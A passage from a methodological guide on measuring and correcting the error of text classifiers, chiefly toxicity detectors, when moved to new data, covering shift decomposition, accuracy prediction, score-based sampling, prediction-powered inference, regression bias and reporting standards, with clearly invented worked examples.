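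change in error = (E_t[L_s] − E_s[L_s]) + E_t[L_t − L_s]

The first part is due to covariate shift and the second to concept shift, which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift. Suppose the classifier mislabels 4% of the posts about sport and 12% of those about politics, and the share of politics rises from 20% to 50%. The error rate rises from 5.6% to 8%, so the covariate part is 2.4 points. If the newspaper also defines toxicity differently, so that the classifier mislabels 15% of political comments, the error rate rises to 9.5%, and the concept part is 1.5 points. The team can estimate the covariate part without target labels, using only the classifier's errors on the source and the new mix of texts. It needs labels from the target to estimate the concept part.

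SHIFT applies this split within groups:

1. The user chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss worth knowing about, for example 5% of the texts and 5 percentage points of accuracy.
2. On one half of the data, the method estimates L_s(x) and how much more common each kind of text is in the target, and uses both to find a group whose error rate rises sharply.
3. On the other half, it tests whether the error rate in that group really rises by more than the chosen limit. A group that stood out by luck will usually fail this test.

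Singh and colleagues tried this on Civil Comments, an archive of news comments. They used a toxicity classifier built on DistilBERT, with comments that mention women as the target and all others as the source. Overall accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the target. But the test gave strong evidence that covariate shift lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in a group of at least 5% of the comments (p = 0.00, after rounding). It gave no evidence of a comparable loss from concept shift (p = 0.83), though this doesn't rule one out. The researchers then used GPT-4o to help compare source and target comments in the affected group, and found that the target comments were more often about politics, society, race and identity.

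In a simulation, the researchers shifted one feature that the classifier relied on and another that hardly mattered. Three standard tests flagged both shifts, while SHIFT flagged only the first. This is an advantage over the two-sample tests, which can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

SHIFT can also help find the cause of a loss of accuracy. The researchers applied it to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, after moving the model from one hospital to another. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group containing 42% of the patients. The feature most closely linked to the loss was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records in different ways. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test no longer detected a significant loss from covariate shift.

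The less the source and target overlap, the less reliable the covariate part is. The method uses what is in effect a domain classifier to estimate how common a kind of text is in each. If this classifier gives a text a 0.9 probability of coming from the target, and both samples are equally large, the text counts as nine times as common there. These ratios stay moderate for comments from a single archive. But when a domain classifier separates source and target almost perfectly, as it did for Arora and colleagues' datasets, most ratios are extremely large or close to zero. (SHIFT caps the probability at 0.999, and so the ratio at 999.) A few unusual posts would then have to represent all the news comments, making the estimate nearly worthless.

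### Predicting accuracy from confidence

A team that detects a shift still doesn't know how accurate its labels are, so researchers have also tried to predict accuracy directly. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts these methods by whether they use the model's confidence, the distance between source and target data, or the agreement between several models.

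The simplest way to predict accuracy on unlabelled data is to average the classifier's confidence in its labels. This average equals the accuracy if the classifier is well calibrated on that data, but the team has only checked calibration on the source data.

In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which doesn't require calibrated scores:

1. Measure the accuracy on held-out source data.
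2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of source items exceeds. If 80% of the labels are right, 80% of the items must lie above the threshold.
3. Predict that the accuracy on the target is the share of target items above the threshold.

Here are both methods with ten items from each of three collections. The numbers are invented, and wrong labels are in bold.

| | Confidence in each label | Average confidence | Share above 0.70 | True accuracy |
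|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out posts | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, **0.86**, 0.80, 0.65, **0.55** | 86% | 80% | 80% |
| News comments | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, **0.88**, 0.76, 0.68, **0.64**, **0.60**, **0.55** | 79% | 60% | 60% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.99, **0.99**, 0.98, **0.98**, 0.97, **0.96**, 0.95, **0.94**, **0.92**, 0.62 | 93% | 90% | 50% |

Eight of the ten posts have the right label, so the threshold must lie between the eighth and ninth highest confidences, for example at 0.70. The number of posts below the threshold must equal the number of errors, but the two groups can contain different posts. Here, one error has a confidence of 0.86, and one correct label has a confidence of 0.65.

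The classifier is less confident on the news comments and makes more mistakes. Its average confidence there greatly overestimates its accuracy, partly because it was already overconfident on the posts. The threshold method corrects for that overconfidence, and its estimate happens to be exactly right.

Both methods fail on the chatbot prompts. The classifier labels politely worded harmful prompts as harmless with high confidence, so both methods predict higher accuracy than on the posts, while the true accuracy is no better than a coin flip. A different threshold would not help much, because the right and wrong labels have nearly the same confidence.

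Real classifiers can be too confident on unfamiliar data. In domains new to it, Shen and colleagues' detector of AI-generated text had an average confidence of at least 94%, but only about 69% of its labels were right.

Comparing models can sometimes uncover confident errors. The team could train the same kind of classifier several times with different random settings and use how often the copies disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This works if the copies make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same posts that "football" is a sign of abuse, they will agree on the wrong label.

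### How well the predictions work

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, tested such methods on film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. Using each collection as the source and each of the others as the target, with three classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), gave 18 combinations. For each combination, Moreo drew 100 test sets of 250 reviews, which changed gradually from only source reviews to only target reviews. Each collection has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so this is close to a pure covariate shift.

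As a baseline, Moreo assumed that accuracy would stay the same as on the source. Averaged over the 18 combinations, this guess was off by 5.0 percentage points, and average thresholded confidence was off by 3.8. Difference of confidence, which uses source samples to estimate how changes in average confidence relate to changes in accuracy, was off by 3.7 points.

The average gain was small. Average thresholded confidence beat the baseline in the nine combinations where the baseline was off by at least 4.4 points, and did worse in the other nine, where the baseline was off by 2.6 points or less. With RoBERTa trained on Yelp and tested on Rotten Tomatoes, it reduced the error from 11.3 points to 2.6. With RoBERTa trained on Rotten Tomatoes and tested on IMDb, it increased the error from 2.5 points to 5.4. Small errors are partly unavoidable, because with 250 reviews and a true accuracy of 90%,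 chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 1.5 points on average.

A prediction like this can therefore indicate a large loss of accuracy, but it is not precise enough to confirm that accuracy has stayed the same. It also becomes less reliable as the shift grows. Moreo found that none of the methods worked well on test sets made up mostly of target reviews, which is the kind of data a team has when it wants to label a completely new source.

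#### Why the type of shift matters

Moreo also proved that predicting accuracy, estimating the base rate and calibrating scores are equivalent problems, meaning that a perfect method for any one of them would solve the other two. In the team's original test, for example, 67% of the 120 flagged posts and 97.7% of the 880 unflagged posts had the right label. If a perfect accuracy predictor returned these two percentages, the team could work out that 80 of the flagged posts and 20 of the unflagged ones were toxic, a base rate of 10%. Conversely, a perfect estimator of base rates would give the accuracy if the team applied it to the flagged and unflagged posts separately. If they applied it to all posts with the same score, it would give the calibrated probability for that score.

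No method is perfect, and because the problems are equivalent, the difficulties of one carry over to the others. Like the corrections for a changed base rate, accuracy prediction can fail when its assumption about the shift is wrong. For example, the LEAP method assumes a pure label shift. It had the best average rank when Moreo simulated label shifts in tables of numerical data, but on the reviews it was no better than assuming that nothing had changed.

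The contrast was even sharper for estimates of the base rate. TransCal, a calibration method designed for covariate shift, gave the best estimates under covariate shift and the worst of 13 methods under label shift. To choose a suitable method, the team would need to know which type of shift it has.

### Why every estimate rests on an assumption

Unlabelled data can't provide that knowledge. If the word "idiot" is twice as common in the news comments as in the posts, the predicted accuracy depends on the assumed type of shift, just as the estimated toxic share does. Take a very simple classifier that flags every text containing the word:

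| | Posts | Comments, if label shift | Comments, if covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with the word | 2.8% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Toxic share | 10% | 45% | 11% |
| Precision | 36% | 80% | 36% |
| Recall | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 58% | 88% |

The two columns for the comments describe the same unlabelled data. Average confidence would give 88% because it applies the probabilities from the posts to the comments, so using it means assuming covariate shift. With more features than a single word, the team might rule out one of the two explanations, but it could never confirm the other, because the labels may also have changed in some third way.

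Suppose two worlds have the same source data and target texts, but different correct labels for those texts. A method without target labels receives the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same estimate. If the true accuracies differ, the estimate is wrong in at least one world, by at least half the difference. At the two newspapers, the classifier's accuracy is 93.6% and 86%, so any such estimate is off by at least 3.8 points at one of them. If nothing limits how the labels may change, the second world could reverse every label. Accuracy would then be 93.6% in one world and 6.4% in the other, and any estimate would be off by at least 43.6 points in one of them.

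Accuracy prediction can still be useful, since labels rarely change that much. But every estimate depends on an assumption about the shift as well as on the data, and neither a better algorithm nor more unlabelled text can remove that assumption. Two million comments would let the team estimate very precisely what the accuracy is if the assumption holds.

Assuming covariate shift is not always enough either, because it lets the team infer labels only for kinds of text that also occur in the source. If 30% of the news comments are unlike any post, the source data places no limit on the error rate for those comments. The overall accuracy could lie anywhere in a range of 30 percentage points, even if no definition has changed. To narrow the range, the team would have to assume that what the classifier learned from the posts also applies to the unfamiliar comments, such as those about gardening.

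Methods that adapt a classifier using only unlabelled target data also have to assume a type of shift, as Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues explain in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026). Their method avoids this assumption by using a small amount of target data with some label information, such as a few comments with noisy labels.

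## Labelling a sample of the new data and correcting the results

If people label a sample of the news comments using the team's codebook, the team can measure its classifier's accuracy on these comments without assuming a particular type of shift. It can also use the sample to correct its published percentages and comparisons.

### Drawing a random sample and choosing its size

In a simple random sample, each of the two million comments is equally likely to be selected. A sample from one busy thread or a keyword search would differ from the rest of the comments, just as the abusive football posts differed from the rest of the social network. As in the relabelling test, the annotators shouldn't see the classifier's output.

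The team can estimate precision by drawing just 200 flagged comments and counting how many are toxic. Estimating recall takes much more labelling, because recall also depends on the toxic comments that the classifier missed, and these are scattered among almost two million unflagged ones.

Suppose the sample contains 200 toxic comments and the classifier flagged 150 of them. The estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 80%. If the team repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true recall. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of toxic comments, so halving it would take 800 toxic comments.

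If 3% of comments are toxic, a random sample needs about 6,700 comments to contain 200 toxic ones. Labelling them would take 84 hours at the pace of the coder who labelled the New Zealand speeches. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about 30 toxic comments, and an estimate based on those 30 would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way.

If the team also wants to choose a new threshold, it should use one part of the sample to choose it and another to measure accuracy. A threshold usually performs better on the comments used to choose it than on other comments.

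### Sampling by model score

The classifier's scores tell the team where toxic comments are likely to be. It can divide the comments into groups by score, draw a random sample from each and weight the labels by how many comments each one represents. Here is an invented example with 2,000 labels:

| Score | Comments | Labelled | Found toxic | Comments per label | Estimated toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
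| High (flagged) | 100,000 | 300 | 135 | 333 | 45,000 |
| Middle | 200,000 | 900 | 63 | 222 | 14,000 |
| Low | 1,700,000 | 800 | 1 | 2,125 | 2,125 |

The estimates add up to 61,125 toxic comments, a base rate of 3.1%. The classifier flagged 45,000 of them, so its recall is 74%, with a margin of about 7 points. A simple random sample would need about 5,200 labels for the same margin.

If the team counted its 2,000 labels without weighting them, it would get a base rate of 10% instead of 3.1%, a recall of 68% instead of 74%, and a false positive rate of 9.2% instead of 2.8%. Only precision would be correct, at 45%, because the team drew the flagged comments at random from all flagged comments.

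The estimate is weakest in the low group, where the annotators found only one toxic comment. If they had found none, the estimated recall would be 76%, and if they had found two, it would be 71%. Even if none of the 800 labelled comments were toxic, up to about 0.4% of the group could still be, which is more than 6,000 comments.

In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) describe two ways to divide the labels among score ranges. One takes the same number from each range. The other, Neyman allocation, takes more from ranges that are large or contain a more even mix of classes. Wu and Resnick also warn against estimating the score distribution of each class directly from such a sample.

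Instead, they fit a calibration curve, which gives the share of toxic comments at each score, and apply it to all the scores. This works because the comments drawn at each score are a random sample of all comments with that score. In a simulation with a true share of 20%, they drew up to 200 items from each of ten score ranges. The curve gave estimates of 20.4% with a strong classifier and 19.7% with a weak one, while adding up the raw scores gave 40% and 35%.

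The team can also let each comment's chance of selection rise smoothly with its score. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), which is about filtering database records with a cheap model and a more reliable one, mixes two rules. For m records with scores A(x), the chance of drawing record x is

η · √A(x) / Σ √A + (1 − η) / m

The first part makes records with high scores more likely to be selected, and the second gives every record the same minimum chance. Without the second part, the sample could miss a whole group of positives that the cheap model scores close to zero, perhaps politely worded harmful requests, and the estimate of recall would be too high. With η at 0.5, every record keeps at least half the chance it would have in a simple random sample. Each label then gets a weight of one divided by its record's chance of selection.

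*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) estimates a deployed classifier's error rate by grouping items by score and sampling them with unequal probabilities. It compares sampling designs by the ratio of their mean squared errors, so a design that is twice as efficient as another has half the mean squared error.

### How many labels are needed when any shift is possible

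With more than two classes, the team needs enough labels for each class, and the rarest classes usually determine how much data it must label. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, worked out how this amount grows when nothing limits how the data may change.

They study prediction sets, in which a classifier returns every plausible label instead of just one. Each class has its own threshold for inclusion. They want the set to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time in every class, while staying as small as possible. Under an unrestricted shift, they can't determine the right thresholds from unlabelled data, so they need labels from the target data.

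For K classes and thresholds accurate to within ε, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to

log K / ε²

Halving the permitted error takes four times as many labels, as it does for recall. The log K term is needed because all the thresholds must be right at once, and it grows slowly with K.

To keep the chance of any failure below δ, the method needs at least m labels per class, where m is the smallest whole number for which 0.9^m is at most δ/(2K) and K is the number of classes. If a class has fewer labels, the method has to include that class in every set. For δ = 5%, m is 42 with two classes, 74 with 60 classes and 91 with 345.

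With random sampling, a team has to label many items to find enough examples of a rare class. At a base rate of 3%, the team would have to label about 1,400 comments on average to find 42 toxic ones. Han and colleagues ran a simulation with 345 classes, in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. They drew 345 × 91 labels at random, which would have been exactly enough if each class had received 91. On average, 59% of the classes received fewer than that.

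Meeting the minimum also doesn't ensure small sets. In a test on 60 types of human action, sets produced with 79 labels per class were 4.4 times as large as those from a simpler method without the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were still 2.3 times as large.

These numbers apply to thresholds for prediction sets, so a team that only wants to know its classifier's accuracy can't use them directly. But the experiments also show why the team should check each class separately. When Han and colleagues set one shared threshold on clip art and applied it to photographs, the prediction sets contained the right label for 98% of the photographs overall but only 19% of those in the worst class.

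### Correcting percentages before comparing them

Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at both newspaper A and newspaper B, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the harmless comments at each. It flags 90% of the toxic comments at A but only 50% at B, where readers use more sarcasm.

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| True toxic share | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 10% | 10% |
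| Corrected with A's error rates | 10% | 5.5% |

Judging by the flags, newspaper A seems to have a much bigger problem than newspaper B. The two-class formula for the base rate removes this difference if the team uses each newspaper's own error rates. For newspaper B, it gives (6.8 − 2)/(50 − 2), or 10%. If the team used newspaper A's recall for newspaper B, the formula would give (6.8 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 5.5%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 6.8%.

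Uncertainty in the error rates makes the corrected share uncertain too. If the recall of 50% was estimated from 200 toxic comments, the true recall could be between 43% and 57%, which would put the corrected share between 8.7% and 11.7%. An error of one percentage point in the false positive rate changes the corrected share about as much, to 8.1% or 11.8%. When the base rate is low, the team therefore needs a precise estimate of the false positive rate as well as recall.

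#### Reusing old labels

A team tracking toxicity over a year may not be able to pay for a new sample every month, in which case it has to assume that some property of the old sample still holds. Wu and Resnick compared two such assumptions. The first, label shift, is that the scores within each class keep the same distribution. The second, a stable calibration curve, is that an item with a given score is as likely to be positive as before.

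They simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier and estimated the new share of positives under each assumption:

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
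| Calibration curve | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

A weak classifier's score carries little information, so the assumption largely determines the result. Assuming a stable curve confines every estimate to the range between the curve's lowest and highest values, which is narrow for a weak classifier. Assuming label shift instead amplifies small changes in the scores. In the last row, this produced an estimate of 98% when the true share was 33%. A strong classifier limits the error from a wrong assumption, so improving the model is worthwhile even if the team plans to correct its output.

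Wu and Resnick also applied their method to comments on news stories. Paid annotators labelled a sample of comments from August 2021 for each of three platforms, and the researchers used these labels to correct Perspective API's scores for 2022. They estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Each platform had its own sample, so the comparison allows for different error rates across platforms, but it assumes that corrections based on the 2021 labels were still valid in 2022.

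#### Toxicity in three collections of chats

For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. They ran OpenAI's moderation service on the texts, and it flagged 2.9% of user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two older collections. Yan and colleagues conclude that ShareChat is less toxic than the existing datasets.

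The study checked its other classifiers against human labels. The topic classifier was right on 82 of 100 messages, and the one that judged whether a chatbot had met a user's request was right 87% of the time. The study reports no such check for the toxicity detectors, so their error rates on ShareChat are unknown.

The figures for the older collections come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which used a random subset of only 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M. If each example counts as one message, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the sample is too small to distinguish 2.9% from 3.08%, even if the detector works equally well on both collections.

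The gap between ShareChat and WildChat is too large to be due to chance, but different error rates on the two datasets could produce it. Suppose 4% of messages are toxic in both. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2.55%, the service would flag 6.05% of messages in WildChat. With a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would flag 2.9% in ShareChat. There is no evidence that these are the real error rates, but neither study rules them out. The two runs were also more than a year apart, and OpenAI may have changed the service in between.

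Zhao and colleagues' own results suggest that OpenAI's service misses many toxic messages. They also ran the Detoxify classifier on WildChat. At least one detector flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers manually checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. If all the flagged messages were toxic, the service's recall would be at most 58%, because the researchers didn't count toxic messages that both detectors had missed.

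In ShareChat, the choice of detector changes whether users or chatbots appear more toxic. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user messages and 1.6% of chatbot replies, while OpenAI's service flagged 2.9% of user messages and 3.2% of replies. At least one detector must make different kinds of error on user messages than on chatbot replies.

ShareChat is probably less toxic than WildChat, since both detectors found less toxicity in it and people are unlikely to share their worst chats publicly. The size of the gap is unknown. Human labels for a few hundred examples from each collection, sampled by detector score and weighted to correct for that sampling, would give a rough estimate.

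### Using labels in a regression

Besides calculating percentages, researchers often use labels in a regression, for example to study whether toxic comments receive more likes. Errors in the labels then bias the estimated relationships, a problem called misclassification bias.

In the simplest case, where the classifier has the same error rates in both groups, the bias makes the difference between them look smaller. If recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%, the difference in flagged shares is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 times the true difference. True shares of 20% and 10% produce flagged shares of 20% and 12.5%, so a difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 7.5. Many researchers therefore think label errors make their estimates conservative, because the errors seem to hide effects and never create them.

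This is true only under narrow conditions. If the error rates differ between the groups, the estimate can move in either direction, as in the newspaper comparison. Even random errors can inflate an effect in a regression with several predictors. Suppose both toxicity and length affect the number of likes, and toxic comments tend to be longer. If the toxicity labels are poor, the regression can't fully account for toxicity and attributes part of toxicity's effect to length.

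*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) demonstrated this with 448,000 news comments and the Perspective API classifier. The classifier did very well, with 92% accuracy and an F1 of 0.79, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments that mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity.

They ran two regressions, each with Perspective's labels and again with human labels. Although Perspective was an accurate classifier, its labels led to an error in both. The first regression predicted whether a comment disclosed the writer's identity, using likes and toxicity. Perspective's labels hid a direct relationship between likes and disclosure that the human labels showed. The second predicted toxicity from likes and identity disclosure. Perspective's labels produced a small, false negative effect of likes that did not appear with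 the human labels.

Reporting precision and recall doesn't fix this. The researchers reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers, and 85% reported such measures, but only one corrected its results.

#### Modelling the errors

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a correction called maximum likelihood adjustment. Suppose the team wants to predict toxicity Y from other variables Z but has only the classifier's label W for most comments. For each of these, the method considers both possible true labels:

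P(W | Z) = Σ P(W | Y = y, Z) · P(Y = y | Z), summed over toxic and not toxic

The last factor is the regression the team cares about. The other describes the classifier's errors, which may depend on Z, so it can represent a classifier that wrongly flags one group more often. These errors can be estimated from the hand-labelled comments, for which Y is known. The method fits both factors together by finding the parameter values that make all the observed labels most probable.

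The researchers compared this correction with three others in simulations. The classifiers were only 72% to 74% accurate, and the corrections used 100 to 400 hand labels. The label was either a predictor or the outcome, and its errors were either random or systematic, meaning related to another variable. When a predictor had systematic errors, using the raw labels reversed the sign of the estimated effect. Maximum likelihood adjustment was the only method whose estimates approached the true values in all four settings.

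However, the method needs a correct model of the classifier's errors. If the classifier makes more mistakes on sarcastic comments and the error model leaves out sarcasm, some bias can remain. The method also treats human labels as correct, and its confidence intervals were inaccurate when there were few hand labels and the outcome was misclassified.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise trying the analysis with hand labels alone first. In their simulations, the resulting estimate was less precise, but the classifier never biased it. If the estimate isn't precise enough, the team can reuse the hand labels to test for systematic errors and correct the automated labels. When the simulations had systematic errors in the outcome, this correction did much better than hand labels alone only in large datasets.

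### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the hand-labelled estimate and uses the model's labels to make it more precise. Here is how it works for the share of toxic comments, with invented numbers:

1. Draw 1,000 comments at random and have people label them. They find 38 toxic ones, or 3.8%.
2. Run the classifier on the same 1,000 comments. It flags 85 of them, or 8.5%, including 30 of the toxic ones.
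3. Run it on all two million comments. It flags 7.25%, so the sample happens to contain too many comments of the kind it flags.
4. Adjust the human estimate for this: 3.8% + ω · (7.25% − 8.5%).

The difference in brackets is called the rectifier. The weight ω depends on how closely the classifier's labels match the human ones. For yes-or-no labels, ω is the share of flagged comments that are toxic minus the share of unflagged comments that are toxic, which here is 30/85 − 8/915 = 0.34. With this weight, the estimate is 3.4%.

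The classifier's errors don't bias this result in large samples, because the same errors occur on both sides of the rectifier and cancel out on average. If the classifier were useless, ω would be near zero and the human estimate would barely change. In the example, the margin falls from 1.2 to 1.0 percentage points, as if the team had labelled about a third more comments. Fixing ω at 1, as one earlier method in effect does, would have given a margin of 1.5 points, which is wider than the margin without the classifier.

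#### Extending the method to error rates and shifted samples

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to recall, the false positive rate and AUROC. For recall, the human estimate in the example is 30 out of 38, or 79%. The model's estimate is the sum of the flagged comments' scores divided by the sum of all scores, with each score treated as the probability that the comment is toxic. If this is 74% in the sample and 70% in the full collection, and ω is 0.5, the improved estimate is 79% + 0.5 · (70% − 74%) = 77%.

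The scores can come from the classifier that the team is evaluating. The calculation still uses the human labels to correct them, unlike accuracy predictions that use confidence alone.

The extension also covers covariate shift between the labelled and unlabelled texts. If π(x) is the chance that a text like x has a human label, the method estimates recall for all the texts together by weighting each labelled text by 1/π(x), as in sampling by score. For the unlabelled texts alone, the weight is (1 − π(x))/π(x), so a text with a 90% chance of being labelled gets a weight of 0.11 and one with a 20% chance gets a weight of 4. The paper's definition of recall correctly counts texts above the threshold, but its printed formula for recall under covariate shift mistakenly counts those at or below it.

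This method requires that labelling depend only on the text and that every kind of text have some chance of being labelled. A team that draws its sample from the news comments can satisfy both conditions by design, and it knows π(x) exactly. If it reuses labels from the social media posts, it has to estimate π(x), and comments unlike any post have no chance of being labelled. The method also fails if the definition of toxicity changes between the posts and the comments.

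Zou and colleagues tested the method on simulated and wine-quality data, not on text. In the simulations, the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The smallest labelled sample in the basic test had 1,000 items, so the results are less informative about recall for very rare classes.

### Dividing the labelling between people and models

A team that needs accurate labels for individual comments, and not just an overall percentage, can have people label the uncertain ones. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this while limiting the total error rate. The system has three annotators: a fast model, a slower model that reasons before answering, and a person. Each text is assigned by comparing its uncertainty score with two thresholds. The fast model labels the least uncertain texts, the slower model labels those in between, and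 the person labels the most uncertain ones.

To set the thresholds, the method needs a calibration sample:

1. Draw a sample of texts and run both models on all of them.
2. Ask for a human label for each text with a known probability, such as 50%.
3. For each pair of thresholds, estimate the error rate of the combined system, giving each labelled text a weight of one over its probability.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for each error rate, and keep only pairs whose limit is below the permitted rate.
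5. Choose the cheapest remaining pair.

Suppose the team permits an error rate of 5% and draws 1,000 comments, about half of which get a human label. Each error among the labelled comments therefore counts twice. If a pair of thresholds produces 12 such errors, the estimated error rate is 2.4% and the 95% upper limit is about 3.5%, so the pair passes. A pair with 20 errors has an estimated rate of 4.0% but an upper limit of 5.5%, so it fails.

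On a set of mathematics problems, the method cost 78.51% less than having experts label everything, and it kept the error rate below 5%. Zeng and colleagues tested it on knowledge questions, mathematics, logic and programming, but not on tasks such as judging toxicity, where people often disagree about the right label.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration sample comes from the same distribution as the texts to be labelled. Thresholds set on social media posts carry no guarantee for news comments, however many posts the team used. The team has to draw the calibration sample from the news comments, and draw a new one if the comments change.

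A limit on total errors also does little to prevent a system from often missing rare classes. If 3% of comments are toxic, a system could stay below a 5% limit by labelling every comment harmless. The method lets the team choose how to count errors, so the team could give a missed toxic comment more weight than a false alarm.

The human labels from the finished system can't replace a random sample. They cover only the comments with the highest uncertainty scores, so they don't show how often the models were confidently wrong. To monitor that, the team has to keep having people label a small random share of the comments that the models label on their own.

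## What to report so that others can judge the labels

To decide how far to trust the team's labels, readers who have never seen the comments need to know what the team labelled, how it did so, and how often the labels were wrong on the news comments themselves.

### What social scientists report now

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals for studies that used a prompted language model to measure a social concept. They found 27 papers with 50 such tasks, nearly all of them annotation tasks.

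For 8 of the 50 tasks, the papers reported no validation, and 5 of these 8 produced data for the paper's main analysis. In just under 40 tasks, the researchers compared the model's output with other labels, usually made by people. For 8 tasks, they used the output of an off-the-shelf tool as a reference, and in 6 of these they hadn't checked the tool on their own data.

Some of the human-labelled samples were tiny, such as 50 out of 68,000 posts. The margin of error depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so 50 posts would be too few even for a much smaller dataset. If 5 of the 50 posts are positive and the model finds 4 of them, its recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 38% to 96%.

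The papers appeared between 2023 and September 2025, so practice may have improved since then.

### The items and the errors they expose

The team should describe its source data by origin, topic, date, language and format, so that readers can compare it with the news comments. A reader who learns that half of the toxic posts came from threads about one football match will suspect that the classifier treats "football" as a sign of abuse. For a prompted model, the team should describe the labelled texts it used to choose the prompt.

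Reporting the full codebook lets readers check for a concept shift. For 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, researchers named the concept with only a word or short phrase, such as "offensive", without defining it. Readers also need to know how well the annotators agreed with each other. An accuracy of 80% is poor if two annotators agree on 95% of comments, but about as good as anyone could expect if they agree on 80%.

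The team should report the exact model version, settings and prompt, because nobody can repeat the labelling without them. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that small changes to the wording, context or choice of model shifted the results of typical business research tasks by 12 to 85 percentage points. The team should also explain how it turned the model's replies into labels, which researchers did for only 6 of the 50 tasks in the survey.

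Refusals and discarded texts can have a large effect on the data even when they are few. Suppose 3% of comments are toxic, and a prompted model refuses to label 2% of all comments. If 60% of the refused comments are toxic, dropping them removes 40% of all toxic comments from the data. Desai and colleagues describe one case in which researchers discarded texts that had triggered a content filter, and another in which they repeated the request until the model returned a number. To judge the effect of either choice, readers need to know how many texts it affected and what kind.

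With the threshold and both base rates, readers can tell whether a label shift has made the precision on source data misleading. The team should report how it chose the threshold and whether it set a new one for the comments.

Readers also need to know how the team chose the comments for human labelling. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends a sample with a balanced number of texts in each class, so that common classes don't dominate the evaluation. A balanced sample is sensible for measuring recall, but it distorts precision. The classifier in the earlier example has a precision of 33% at a base rate of 3%, but its precision would be 94% on a balanced sample. Readers who know the sampling rates can correct for this.

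The team should publish error counts as well as percentages for each class and each group of texts that it compares. Readers can then calculate confidence intervals and the measures they prefer, and see whether any group has many errors despite a good average. The team should also publish calibration results so that readers know whether they can treat the classifier's scores as probabilities.

Finally, the team should list the uses it has not tested. Desai and colleagues mention that Sultan and colleagues labelled headlines for four concepts but validated only the one most central to their research question.

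### A specimen report

Here is a short report for the team's toxicity classifier, with invented details. The target figures come from the earlier example of sampling by score, and brackets show approximate 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimating the share of toxic comments under a newspaper's articles |
| Source data | 10,000 short English posts from one social network, 2024; half of the toxic posts from threads about one football match |
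| Target data | 2,000,000 English comments from one newspaper, January 2025 to June 2026 |
| Codebook | Perspective API's definition of toxicity; full instructions in the appendix |
| Annotators | Two per text, with disagreements settled by discussion; kappa of 0.69 on posts and 0.66 on comments |
| Model | Fine-tuned BERT, no prompt; exact version and settings in the appendix |
| Threshold | 0.60, for the best F1 on 1,000 development posts; not reset for the comments |
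| Sample of comments | Random within score groups: 300 of 100,000 flagged, 900 of 200,000 middle, 800 of 1,700,000 low |
| Toxic comments in the sample | 135 flagged, 63 middle, 1 low |
| Base rate | Source 10%, raised by sampling; target 3.1% (2.7% to 3.4%) |
| Precision | Source 67%; target 45% (39% to 51%) |
| Recall | Source 80%; target 74% (67% to 81%) |
| Precision by newspaper section | Politics 66 of 120, 55% (46% to 64%); sport 30 of 100, 30% (22% to 40%); other 39 of 80, 49% (38% to 60%) |
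| Calibration | Flagged comments: average score 0.85, but only 45% toxic |
| Discarded or shortened | 9,000 comments without text left out; 31,000 long comments cut to 512 tokens |
| Not tested | Recall by section; other newspapers and languages; later comments; decisions about individual users |

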